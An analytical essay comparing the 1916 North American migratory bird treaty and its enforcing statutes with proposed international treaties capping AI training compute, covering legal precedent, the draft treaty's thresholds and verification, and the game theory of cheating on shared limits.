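# The North American Migratory Bird Treaty as a precedent for international caps on AI training compute

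## The bird treaty, training compute and the question of precedent

In August 1916 the United States and Great Britain, which then conducted Canada's foreign relations, signed a treaty to protect the birds that migrate between Canada and the United States. It banned hunting of the listed species for part or all of the year. The national laws that followed ended legal market hunting, the killing of wild birds to sell their meat or feathers. Some researchers now want governments to limit by treaty the amount of computation that anyone may use to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Both the treaty and the proposal require joint restraint from parties that could each gain by killing more birds or using more computation. Whether the bird treaty is a useful guide to a computation treaty depends on how each works and on what the precedent is meant to support.

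### One treaty and two acts

The Environment & Society Portal's *Convention for the Protection of Migratory Birds* dates the treaty to 1916, Canada's Migratory Birds Convention Act to 1917, and the US Migratory Bird Treaty Act to 1918. People often date the treaty to 1918, the year of the US statute. Here "the 1916 Convention" means the treaty and "the 1918 Act" means the US statute.

In the *Convention between the United States and Great Britain* (1916), the two governments promised to pass, or propose to their legislatures, the laws needed to carry it out. A hunter in Missouri faced a federal penalty only after Congress had passed such a law. The diplomacy itself was quick. The two countries signed the treaty on August 16, the US Senate consented thirteen days later, and the treaty took effect on December 7, when the governments exchanged ratifications.

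### Why state and provincial game laws failed

Demand for meat, quills and ornamental feathers grew through the nineteenth century as Americans became richer, and Ronis (2016) describes severe declines among swans, geese and ducks. The passenger pigeon, once among the most common birds on the continent, died out. States had game laws, and one of Connecticut's had reached the Supreme Court by 1896, so Ronis overstates the case in writing that essentially no regulations governed bird hunting. But a state's laws could not protect birds that migrated beyond its borders.

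A duck might hatch on the Canadian prairie, rest in the Dakotas in October and winter in Louisiana. A province could protect it with a close season (a part of the year in which hunting a species is forbidden), but hunters further along the route could shoot it once it flew south. A state that protected ducks in spring likewise had no control over what happened on the nesting grounds. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), government lawyers argued that each state had an interest in its birds while they were in Canada but no power to protect them there. Lofgren, in *Missouri v. Holland 252 U.S. 416 (1920)*, also describes key states as "unable or unwilling" to end the killing by themselves.

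Congress twice tried to protect birds without a treaty. The Lacey Act of 1900 banned shipping illegally taken game across state lines, which helped only where a law already restricted hunting. The Weeks-McLean Act of 1913 placed migratory game and insect-eating birds "within the custody and protection of the government of the United States" (quoted in *United States v. Shauver*, 1914) and directed the Department of Agriculture to write hunting rules. Two federal district courts held the act unconstitutional. Both relied on *Geer v. Connecticut*, in which the Supreme Court had treated wild game as something each state controlled on behalf of its people.

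The act's sponsors had expected this. According to EBSCO, Senator George McLean introduced a resolution asking the president to negotiate a treaty a month after the act became law, because the states had moved so quickly to challenge it. The treaty therefore both brought Canada in and gave Congress a way to exercise a power that the lower courts had denied it.

Missouri challenged that route by suing to stop a federal game warden from enforcing the 1918 Act. It lost, with two justices dissenting. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that Missouri's claim rested on the presence of birds that "yesterday had not arrived, tomorrow may be in another State". He thought protecting them required national action together with another country.

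| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1900 | Congress passes the Lacey Act against interstate trade in illegally taken game |
| 1913 | Congress passes the Weeks-McLean Act, the first federal law on hunting migratory birds |
| 1914–15 | Two district courts hold the Weeks-McLean Act unconstitutional |
| 1916 | The United States and Great Britain conclude the Convention |
| 1917 | Canada passes the Migratory Birds Convention Act |
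| 1918 | The United States passes the Migratory Bird Treaty Act |
| 1920 | The Supreme Court upholds the treaty and the 1918 Act in *Missouri v. Holland* |

The 1918 Act starts from a general prohibition. The digest in the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Migratory Bird Treaty Act of 1918* lists hunting, killing, possessing, selling, buying and shipping any bird the treaty covers among the acts forbidden unless regulations permit them. Federal officials decide what to permit and when, taking into account how abundant a species is and when it migrates. States may set stricter rules than the federal ones, but not looser ones. The treaty doesn't specify bag limits, the number of birds one hunter may take in a day, and each government sets its own.

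### Training runs, chips and FLOP

The AI models at issue are very large collections of numbers called parameters. In a training run, a program feeds the model text or other data, measures how far its output is from the desired output, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The program repeats these steps an enormous number of times. Nearly all of the work is multiplication and addition, and a single multiplication or addition of two numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it.

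That total differs from speed, which engineers measure in FLOP per second. A small cluster can reach the same total as a big one by running longer. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how governments might enforce AI agreements, notes that a treaty could set its limit in either unit.

The processors that do this work are called AI chips, and Nvidia's H100 is a common standard for comparing them. Companies install them by the thousand in data centres, buildings that supply the electricity and cooling they need. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Their supply chain is narrow. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all of the extreme-ultraviolet machines used to print the finest circuits, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips. Stages like these are called choke points. Nearly all the goods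 in a trade pass through them, so a few controls there reach many actors.

According to the notes to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, 16 H100s need around a week to perform 10^22 FLOP. The table below scales that figure up to make larger FLOP counts easier to picture.

| Training compute | Where the number appears | H100s needed to finish in one week |
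|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Level at which the draft treaty would start monitoring | 16 |
| 10^24 FLOP | Level above which the draft treaty would ban training | 1,600 |
| 3 × 10^24 FLOP | Training of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025 | 4,800 |
| 10^25 FLOP | Threshold in EU law | 16,000 |
| 10^26 FLOP | Threshold in Californian law | 160,000 |

The chip counts are on the low side because the anchor is based on each H100 running at about its rated peak, which real training runs don't reach. Developers also train for months rather than a week. Over three months, 10^26 FLOP would take a little over 12,000 H100s at the same optimistic rate.

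### Caps and reporting thresholds

A compute cap forbids training runs above a stated number of FLOP. A reporting threshold is also set in FLOP, but crossing it only triggers duties such as disclosure. The two are easy to confuse because both appear in legal texts as a large power of ten. Laws with reporting thresholds are already in force.

Under the EU's AI Act, a model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP (European Commission, *Article 51*). It is then classed as general-purpose AI with systemic risk, which carries additional obligations. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that a developer may contest the presumption. The Commission can change the threshold as hardware and algorithms improve. Article 51 does not limit the size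 of the models that developers may train.

California's SB 53, in effect since January 1, 2026, also sets no ceiling on training compute, and its threshold is ten times higher. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's text of the statute, defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who deploys such a model must publish a transparency report. Developers must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

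New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Congress had not enacted a comprehensive framework by September 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). The closest American proposal to a ceiling is one that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, announced on November 18. Rubio-Licht's *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (2026) reports that it would give the state emergency shutdown powers and cap "recursive self-improvement", the use of AI to build better AI. The proposal is not yet law and would bind only one state.

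These thresholds show that a statute can define training compute and require a company to track it, which a cap would also need to do. They offer much less precedent for checking the count. SB 53 requires a state agency to review the law's definitions every year, partly to find a definition that people outside the company could verify. A cap would also put far more pressure on the accuracy of the count, because a company just above it would have to give up the model, while a company just above a reporting threshold has to produce some documents.

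### Whether an international cap exists

As of early December 2026, there are proposals for an international cap on training compute, but no binding cap exists. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight of these proposals, and Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines how governments might eventually loosen such a cap.

The United States and China, whose agreement would matter most, have agreed to narrower measures than a cap on training compute. After a summit in Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). According to the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen in November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi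 agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). His account includes no limit on training. Trump had rejected a slowdown in September. Hsiao (2026), in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*, adds that the executive who had proposed pacing development conceded that a verifiable limit between the two countries might not be achievable.

### Three meanings of "precedent"

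Lawyers use "precedent" for an earlier decision that later courts follow or that justifies a later act. *Missouri v. Holland* is one such precedent. It supports the view that a valid treaty allows Congress to legislate on matters that would otherwise belong to the states, so a compute treaty could override state AI laws that conflicted with it. But the case has no legal authority in China, and the United States may not need it. The obstacle in 1916 was the doctrine that states controlled wild game, and nobody claims that states control chips that companies buy and sell across state lines.

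In ordinary speech, a precedent is more often proof that something can happen because it has happened before. The bird treaty shows that governments sometimes agree to restrain a profitable activity for the sake of a shared resource. Few critics of compute caps deny this. They doubt that this particular limit would work, given the rivals involved and an activity that takes place indoors. The treaty's success answers them only to the extent that the two cases share the features that made the treaty work.

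Precedent can also mean a design to copy, which requires less similarity between the two cases. A compute treaty might borrow the arrangement in which the international text fixes the outer limits and national regulators adjust the details, even if the politics of 1916 will not return. Finke expects governments to place more confidence in terms that have worked in earlier agreements. But Finke ranks precedent last among the things that would matter to governments when choosing the conditions for loosening a cap, behind accuracy about the risk, national sovereignty and ease of verification. Finke's survey of arms control and environmental agreements, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, does not include the bird treaty.

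### Four questions for the evidence

The court's opinion is enough to assess the treaty as legal authority. Assessing it as a precedent in the other two senses requires comparing how the treaty and a compute cap work on four questions: what the agreement limits, who can see a breach, what a party gains by breaching, and how the parties learn whether the limit works.

The bird laws limited the harmful act itself, killing birds, and the trade that paid for it, whereas a compute cap limits one of the inputs to AI development. In the notes to the draft treaty, its drafters concede that they would rather have based the limits on what the trained system can do. Finke points out that AI would keep improving under a cap, because better data and algorithms produce more capable systems with the same number of FLOP.

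Verification, or checking that another party is keeping the agreement, is harder for a compute cap than for the bird treaty. Shooting is loud, and dealers have to show their goods to customers to sell them. A training run takes place inside a building, on chips that may be used the next day to answer customers' questions. A party may also have hidden capacity, meaning AI chips outside any declared or monitored facility.

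Cheating on a compute cap could also be more tempting than cheating on the bird treaty was. A poacher gained the price of some ducks, and Canada did not become less secure if a few hunters in Maine cheated. A government that secretly broke a compute cap might gain a lead over its main rival in a technology with military uses. In the scenario Finke considers, where no party can switch off another's chips, the main reason to comply is the damage a violation would do to a government's reputation.

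Finally, the parties need a way to find out whether their restraint is achieving anything. Bird counts will eventually show if a close season is too short, but there is no comparable count of the harms that a compute cap is meant to prevent. Finke notes that governments would first have to agree on which risk they were limiting AI to avoid, and the candidates range from human extinction and engineered pandemics to mass unemployment.

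## What the legal texts limit

The 1916 *Convention between the United States and Great Britain* has nine short articles, most of them about which birds could not be hunted and in which months. In the preamble, the two governments attributed the danger of extermination to a lack of protection while birds were nesting or travelling to and from their breeding grounds, and called for "some uniform system of protection" on both sides of the border. What a compute treaty could copy depends on how uniform the resulting system was and how much of it national law had to supply.

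### The Convention, article by article

Article I sorts the birds into three groups. The game birds are waterfowl, cranes, rails, shorebirds and pigeons. The insect-eating birds include robins, swallows, warblers and woodpeckers, along with any other perching bird that lives mainly on insects. The third group, "other migratory nongame birds", includes gulls, herons, loons, puffins and terns. Hawks, eagles and owls are missing, presumably because the governments set out to save birds that were useful to people or harmless, and many farmers thought hawks were neither.

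Articles II to IV set the close seasons.

| Birds | When the Convention forbade hunting |
|---|---|
| Game birds in general | March 10 to September 1, with at most three and a half months of hunting in the rest of the year |
| Shorebirds in the Maritime Provinces and the Atlantic states north of Chesapeake Bay | February 1 to August 15, with the same ceiling on the rest |
| Cranes, swans, curlew, band-tailed pigeons and most other shorebirds | All year, for ten years |
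| Wood duck and eider | All year for at least five years, or else refuges or other suitable rules |
| Insect-eating birds | All year |
| Other nongame birds | All year, except that Indigenous people could take auks, murres, puffins and a few similar species for food and clothing |

The general close season left about 190 days when hunting could be legal, and each government chose a season of three and a half months or less within that period. Canada could open its season early, before the ducks left, and the United States could open later, as they arrived.

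The ten-year closure, which ran to December 1926, had exceptions from the start. Hunters could still shoot woodcock, snipe, two kinds of plover and two kinds of yellowlegs, and provincial officials in British Columbia set the seasons there for cranes, swans and curlew. The article on wood duck and eider is even looser, since a government could satisfy it with whatever regulations it thought appropriate.

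Article V protected nests and eggs. Article VI banned shipping birds out of a state or province during its close season, and banned cross-border trade in birds taken at any time against the law of the place they came from. Packages of birds crossing the border had to carry the shipper's name and address and an accurate statement of the contents. Under Article VII, officials could issue permits to kill birds that were seriously damaging crops or other local interests. The permits lapsed when the emergency passed, and the holder could not sell the birds.

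These trade rules do not ban sale in general, so the treaty text by itself did not end market hunting. Under the Convention alone, a dealer could still sell a duck that a hunter had shot legally in November. The Convention bans sale outright only for birds killed under the crop-damage permits and birds that Indigenous hunters took under their exemptions.

In Article VIII, the two governments promise national legislation. Article IX sets a term of fifteen years, to December 1931, after which the Convention continued from year to year unless one government had given twelve months' notice. The Convention has no amendment procedure, so the two countries had to negotiate again to change its terms, as they did for a protocol in 1995.

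### What "joint harvest limits" meant

In the Convention, the two governments agreed on a list of birds and the outer dates for hunting, but they did not set a total harvest or divide one between themselves. Each country handled nearly everything else separately, writing its own rules within the agreed dates and enforcing them on its own hunters. The Convention set up no shared count or inspectorate, and it provided no sanction against a government that failed to do its part.

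The Convention banned the killing of warblers and gulls, but for ducks and geese it limited only the length of the hunting season. The contrast between a bird treaty that limits the harmful act and a compute cap that limits an input is therefore less sharp. A season of three and a half months was lawful whether ten thousand hunters carried single-shot guns or a million carried repeaters, though the million would kill far more ducks. Season length was a proxy for the number of birds killed, much as FLOP are a proxy for what an AI model can do, so national bag limits were needed to restrict the kill further. Either government could tighten its own rules without the other's consent as soon as it saw that the season limit wasn't working.

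### What the 1918 Act added

The ban on sale came from the 1918 Act, whose general prohibition also covers possession. The possession rule made the ban much easier to enforce. A warden who found a barrel of ducks in a dealer's cold store in April did not have to show who had shot them or where, because possessing them was illegal unless an exception applied. Congress left one legal source of supply by letting farms and preserves continue to breed and sell game birds for food.

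The Act also extended the effect of local rules beyond their borders. Section 4 of the *Migratory Bird Treaty Act* (1918) makes it unlawful to carry a bird into another state or country if it was taken in violation of the law of the state it came from. States were free to set stricter rules, and carrying a bird taken in violation of those rules across the state line became a federal offense. According to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service, the Act also bars imports of birds taken in violation of Canadian law. American customs and game officers could therefore help enforce Canadian rules, though the Convention gave neither country any right to inspect the other.

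Officials could seize illegal birds, and courts could fine or imprison offenders. After Congress revised the penalties in 1960, an ordinary violation carried a maximum penalty of a $500 fine or six months in prison. Taking birds to sell them became a felony, with a maximum penalty of a $2,000 fine and two years in prison. In 1986 Congress narrowed the felony to people who acted "knowingly".

Most of the working detail was in the regulations. The contents page of the U.S. Department of Agriculture's *Migratory-Bird Treaty-Act Regulations and Text of Federal Laws* (1928) lists about six pages for the regulations, three for the Convention and one for the Act. Officials could revise the regulations without a new treaty or vote in Congress. The statute was also easy to extend, and Congress later amended it to carry out treaties with Mexico, Japan and the Soviet Union.

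### *Missouri v. Holland* and the power to carry out a treaty

According to Lofgren, the district courts that struck down the Weeks-McLean Act found that Congress had exceeded its power over interstate commerce, intruded on the states' general power to regulate conduct within their borders, and displaced the states as trustees of wild animals for their citizens. These overlapping objections all rested on the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states or the people the powers that the Constitution does not give to the federal government.

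Missouri brought much the same case against the 1918 Act. As Holmes summarized it, the state complained that the Act interfered with its reserved rights and also claimed a financial interest as owner of the wild birds within its borders. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the power to make treaties reaches further than what Congress could do alone. If the treaty was valid, Congress could pass the 1918 Act as a "necessary and proper means" of putting it into effect.

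Holmes rejected Missouri's ownership claim by pointing out that nobody possesses a wild bird. In the extract that HistoryCentral's *Missouri vs. Holland* (1920) reproduces, he calls the state's title "a slender reed". Buck (2023), in *Migratory Bird Treaty Act*, writes that the law established federal ownership of the birds, which goes further than the opinion. Holmes needed only to find that the states' claim did not exclude federal regulation.

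The Supreme Court returned to the treaty power in *Bond v. United States* (2014). Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania woman, had spread toxic chemicals on a rival's car door, mailbox and doorknob, and the rival burned her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the statute implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention. All nine justices agreed that the conviction could not stand. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six of them, held that courts should not read a statute implementing a treaty as reaching purely local crimes unless Congress has clearly said so. He did not reconsider *Missouri v. Holland*. The other three justices would have gone further. Justice Antonin Scalia, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, argued that a treaty gives Congress no legislative power that it would otherwise lack.

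A US law implementing a compute treaty would probably survive even on Scalia's view, because Congress can regulate AI chips and cloud services as interstate commerce. After *Bond*, though, Congress would have to state plainly that the law covers private companies, universities and individuals, and what size of computer brings them under it. A limit stated in FLOP or number of chips would make this clearer than a broad definition of "artificial intelligence", which a court might well narrow if prosecutors used it against a student with a few machines.

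*Missouri v. Holland* also does not support laws that violate express constitutional protections. Holmes noted that the bird treaty did not contravene any "prohibitory words" in the Constitution. A law that took chips from their owners would have to compensate them under the Fifth Amendment, and a law that stopped people from publishing research would be subject to the First Amendment's protection of speech. Neither was a serious problem for hunting regulations.

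### A draft compute treaty

Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that argues for halting the development of superintelligence, have drafted the full text of such a treaty. They released *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* in November 2025, and a version without the appendices appeared in conference proceedings in 2026. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They offer the treaty's articles as an illustration and call their numbers best guesses.

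The central rule would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Further training of existing models would have a lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP. A developer would need permission before starting a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Its government would report the run to an international technical body, with the code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then both have to approve in writing, and the run could use only methods on an approved list. Anyone could train freely below 10^22 FLOP. People could also keep using models from before the agreement, including the 50 to 100 that had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025.

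As in the 1918 Act, activity in the middle band is illegal until an official permits it. An earlier version of the text, If Anyone Builds It's *Article IV*, treats a run as approved if the agency does not respond within thirty days, although the agency can extend that period. An understaffed agency would therefore let runs through by default under the earlier version but delay them under the newer draft.

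A second limit would require any cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility open to monitoring. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters. They would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Monitors would also track new chips from the factory to the installation site.

An undeclared cluster just under the limit of 16 H100s could pass the reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP undetected in about a week, but would need about two years to reach the banned level of 10^24. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would exceed the cluster limit by accident.

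The chip rule limits training by regulating possession, as the possession rule did for duck hunting. An inspector who finds 200 undeclared H100s in a warehouse has found a violation, whether or not anyone has trained a model on them. The chip rule is the harder of the two to enforce. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* acknowledges that clusters as small as 16 H100s probably cannot be monitored reliably.

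MIRI counts FLOP because a regulator can estimate them before training starts, while a model's abilities become known only afterwards, when it may be too late. The choice of 10^24 is a gamble. Nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model would need, so MIRI set the limit well below current frontier models, at a level a developer could reach for about a million dollars. A fixed limit may allow more capable models as algorithms improve, and Scher and colleagues take this problem seriously enough to restrict research as well.

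Those restrictions would cover better training methods for general-purpose models, ways of spreading training across scattered sites, and improvements in the design and manufacture of AI chips. The technical body would classify each line of work as controlled, meaning that governments monitor it, or banned. The ban would extend to funding, teaching and publishing. Officials could check compliance by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in high-risk organizations. The drafters estimate that the leading AI companies together employ about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough to make these checks conceivable.

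Nothing in the 1916 Convention resembles these limits on research, whose equivalent would have been a ban on designing better shotguns. They would also be the part of a US statute most vulnerable in court. The drafters cite as precedent the secrecy that American law has imposed on nuclear weapons data since 1946, but they acknowledge that the courts never settled whether that secrecy is constitutional. The best chance to settle it came in 1979, when the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case.

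### Who decides, and who can leave

Under the draft, an Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. The Council would decide by consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions. Other countries could join the agreement and propose amendments, but only the Council could adopt them.

| | 1916 Convention | Draft by Scher and colleagues |
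|---|---|---|
| Object | Killing listed birds, taking their eggs and trading in illegal catches | Large training runs, AI chips and some AI research |
| Number | Dates and a longest season of three and a half months; no number of birds | Ban above 10^24 FLOP; permission needed from 10^22; at most 16 H100-equivalents per unmonitored cluster |
| Verifier | Each government, for its own hunters | A technical body, plus American and Chinese inspectors and intelligence services |
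| Penalty | None between governments; national law punishes individuals | Sanctions, loss of chips and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes |
| Exit | After fifteen years, with twelve months' notice and no reason needed | Twelve months' notice, only for extraordinary events; the leaver gives up its large clusters and chipmaking equipment |
| Amendment | No procedure; the parties must negotiate again | Consensus of the Executive Council; the technical body can adjust numbers, subject to veto |

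The draft's provisions on verification and punishment are far stricter than the Convention's, but the difference is smaller in practice for its two main members, the United States and China. A country that suspects another of hiding a data centre can request a challenge inspection, and the host must admit inspectors within 24 hours. But the inspection needs the consensus of the Council, so either the United States or China could block one on its own soil. Either could also block a finding that it had broken the agreement.

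The remaining option is for a party to act alone. Each of the two powers would run its own verification effort, and any party with credible evidence could take what the draft calls "protective actions", from cyberattacks to air strikes on data centres. The other parties promise in advance not to treat such actions as aggression, but neither power seems likely to keep that promise after a strike on its own territory. The veto is less of an obstacle with smaller countries, which have no seat on the Council and could not stop an inspection. The agreement between Washington and Beijing would depend on what each side would do by itself if the other cheated, much as the one between Washington and Ottawa did in 1916, though the stakes are much higher with AI.

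Congress would also have to decide whether US law should adopt each new international FLOP limit automatically or wait for an American regulator to adopt it. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change the limits immediately for thirty days, after which the Council would have to agree. Under the bird laws, an American official, at first the secretary of agriculture, revised the rules within the treaty's bounds. Automatic adoption would be faster, but companies could be prosecuted under a limit that no American official had set.

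The terms for leaving differ most. Finke favours a five-year agreement, closer in form to the Convention, during which a new organization would work out the conditions for raising the cap. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Finke would also let a country leave early, in extraordinary circumstances, with only four months' notice. That is about the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre, so members could still respond if an outsider began to catch up. Scher and colleagues worry instead that a member might leave in order to race ahead, so they would require it to disarm as it left.

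A fixed term would also be riskier for a compute cap than it was for the bird treaty. Finke points out that developers who expect a cap to lapse can use the time to prepare. A company can accumulate data centres for years and start a very large training run on the day the cap expires. A duck hunter in 1930 had little to gain from preparing for the Convention's possible end in 1931, because he could not store up hunting for later.

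### Two other proposals

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) uses the same ceiling of 10^24 FLOP but starts regulating at 10^21. Its ban covers possession and use as well as training, so owners would have to switch off existing models above the ceiling, which the later draft would leave running. Its institutions are much less developed than the later draft's. Governments would report their own large concentrations of chips and promise to negotiate an inspection agency later. An annual conference would review the ceiling, and a country could withdraw with six months' notice. The treaty would take effect 60 days after any two countries ratified it, so it could be in force without binding anyone able to train a frontier model.

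Anthony Aguirre's *How to not build AGI*, part of Keep the Future Human, proposes a cap of 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times higher than the other two, with reporting from 10^25. It would also limit running a model to 10^20 FLOP per second, roughly what 100,000 H100s can do. To close a loophole, its accounting rules would count a large model's FLOP toward the total for a small model trained on its output.

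Aguirre's plan begins with national action. In an example from the appendixes to *Keep the Future Human*, the United States first asks companies to pause training runs above the cap and warns other countries that it may lift the pause if they don't follow. It then reaches an agreement with China and the other chipmaking countries, and each member gives the limits legal force in its own law. This is close to the arrangement of 1916 to 1918, which combined international limits with national statutes. The main difference is that large clusters would need regular permission from a remote regulator to keep computing, and the chips would report their use directly to an international agency.

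## What game theory predicts about shared birds and competing AI developers

No court or police force could make the United States and Great Britain keep the 1916 Convention, or make the United States and China keep a compute cap. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) explains that such a treaty needs to ensure that no country can gain by staying out of it and no member can gain by failing to carry it out. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, shows which payoffs meet these conditions. Duck hunting meets them fairly easily, but AI development may not, depending mostly on what each side believes would happen to the winner of an AI race.

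### A flock that two countries hunt

A flock grows slowly when it is small, fastest at a medium size, and hardly at all near the largest size its habitat can support. Hunters can take each year's growth indefinitely. An owner of the whole flock would count the future ducklings lost with each duck shot and stop before depleting the flock. *The Comparative Institutions Approach to Wildlife Governance* (Lueck, 2018) explains that when nobody owns the flock, hunters kill too many birds because none of them bears the loss their kill causes to the flock's size and productivity. Landowners can sometimes solve this by controlling who hunts, if the animals stay on their land. But migrating waterfowl cross thousands of miles, and Lueck argues that far too many people owned parts of that landscape for private contracts to work.

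National game laws can restrain the hunters within each country, but the same problem remains between the two governments. Suppose the flock is worth 3 units a year to each country while both keep to an agreed season. If one country overhunts, it gains an extra 4 this year, but the lost breeding reduces the flock's value by 6, or 3 for each country, since both hunt the same birds. That country ends up with 3 + 4 − 3 = 4, and its neighbour with 0. If both overhunt, each ends up with 3 + 4 − 6 = 1.

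| | Neighbour restrains | Neighbour overhunts |
|---|---|---|
| Country restrains | 3 (R, the reward) | 0 (S, the sucker's payoff) |
| Country overhunts | 4 (T, the temptation) | 1 (P, the punishment) |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever its neighbour does, each country does better by overhunting, so both end up with a payoff of 1 when they could have had 3. A penalty of more than 1 for overhunting would solve the problem, but no third party can force a country to accept one, according to a study of environmental treaties published by FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency.

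The example also depends on both countries having a large stake in the flock. A country that bore only one-sixth of each loss would get 5 when both overhunted, so it would have no reason to sign a treaty that gave it 3.

### Why repetition helps

Ducks return every autumn, so a government that cheats this year has later seasons to lose. Suppose each government restrains its hunters for as long as the other does, and after a single breach lets them overhunt forever. Game theorists call this a grim trigger. Let δ be the weight a government puts on next year's benefits compared with this year's, between 0 and 1. Restraint is then worth R/(1 − δ) in total. Cheating brings T once and P in every later year, or T + δP/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good when

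δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the duck payoffs, the threshold is (4 − 3)/(4 − 1), or one third. If a breach were worth 20 instead of 4, the threshold would be 17/19, or about 0.89.

| Weight on next year (δ) | Restrain forever | Cheat when T = 4 | Cheat when T = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 5 | 21 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 13 | 29 |

Only an extraordinarily short-sighted government would have a δ below one third. The 0.89 threshold is harder to meet because δ reflects both how much a government discounts future benefits and the chance that the agreement ends for an unrelated reason, such as an election or a war. With no risk of collapse, a government could discount by about 12 percent a year and still reach 0.89. A government that discounts by 3 percent a year but sees a one-in-ten annual chance of collapse has a δ of about 0.87, which is too low.

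Slow detection has a similar effect. If a breach takes n years to detect, the cheater collects T for n years, and δ^n replaces δ in the condition. At a δ of 0.9, the duck agreement would hold even if detection took ten years, as long as the flock survived that long. The agreement with a temptation of 20 would fail if detection took two years.

FAO's study, drawing on Barrett's work, describes a problem with the grim trigger. After a breach, both countries would rather go back to restraint, at 3 each, than continue the punishment at 1 each. Each can foresee this, so the threat of endless punishment isn't believable. It is more credible to have the cheater restrain its hunters for a season while the injured country overhunts. The injured country then has no reason to waive the punishment, because it gets 4 instead of the 3 it gets from ordinary cooperation. In the duck example, one such season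 is enough to deter cheating at the same threshold of one third. It would do little against a temptation of 20, because the cheater would gain 17 and then lose 3.

### When one breach ends the game

All of these punishments require a next season. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, point out that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be developed only once. They define AGI as AI that can substitute for people on most or all economically and militarily relevant tasks. If the first country to develop it gained a permanent advantage, its rival could no longer punish it for cheating. The cheater would then collect T every year, and T/(1 − δ) is larger than R/(1 − δ) for any δ. Patience, which holds the bird agreement together, would make cheating more attractive, because a patient government values a permanent lead more.

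Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an argument of this kind in 2024. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong that disagrees with him, quotes him as saying that any arms-control arrangement near superintelligence would be extremely unstable because being months behind could mean being behind forever. The post also quotes Hunter Ash, who argues that a country can build a nuclear weapon and never fire it, but that building a superintelligence would be the same act as using it, leaving the rival nothing to retaliate with.

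This argument is strong against a cap set just below the dangerous level, but weaker against a low one. In a repeated version of Abraham and colleagues' model, AGI arrives with some probability in each round, and until then the countries earn smaller returns from ordinary AI. If AGI is unlikely enough to arrive in any one round, and mutual caution brings higher returns in the meantime than mutual haste, the threat to speed up can keep both countries cautious. Existing models have passed the draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, so a run slightly over it would be very unlikely to produce a superintelligence. The other side would have some time to discover the breach and respond, though that time would shrink as algorithms improved.

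### How many breaches a limit can tolerate

Unlike governments, individual hunters and companies are subject to a police force. A penalty deters them if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the gain from the offence. If a hunter makes $10 from illegal ducks, the penalty has to exceed $500 when wardens catch one offence in fifty, but only $100 when they catch one in ten.

Some hunters will still cheat, but the flock can survive some cheating. If illegal shooting adds 1 percent to the kill, the remaining birds still breed, and officials can shorten the next season to compensate. Each illegal kill adds a little damage, so a law that stops most poaching delivers most of the benefit. The exception is a species down to its last few birds, which one careless party of hunters could wipe out.

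If twenty companies and governments could exceed a compute cap, and each had a 1 percent chance per year of doing so undetected, the chance of at least one hidden breach within ten years would be 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87 percent. A 1 percent annual breach rate would be excellent compliance if harm grew in proportion to the number of breaches, but if a single breach could cause a catastrophe, the cap would probably fail. To keep the ten-year chance of a hidden breach below 5 percent, each party's annual chance would have to be about one in 3,900.

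Heavier penalties can make up for weak detection only to a point. Deterring a breach worth $100 billion with an even chance of detection requires a penalty of more than $200 billion, and few companies have that much to lose. Regulators can fine a poacher who still has the ducks as easily in December as in October, but they might be unable to punish the developer of a very powerful system once training has finished. Deterring the most dangerous runs therefore depends on the chance of detecting them before training is complete.

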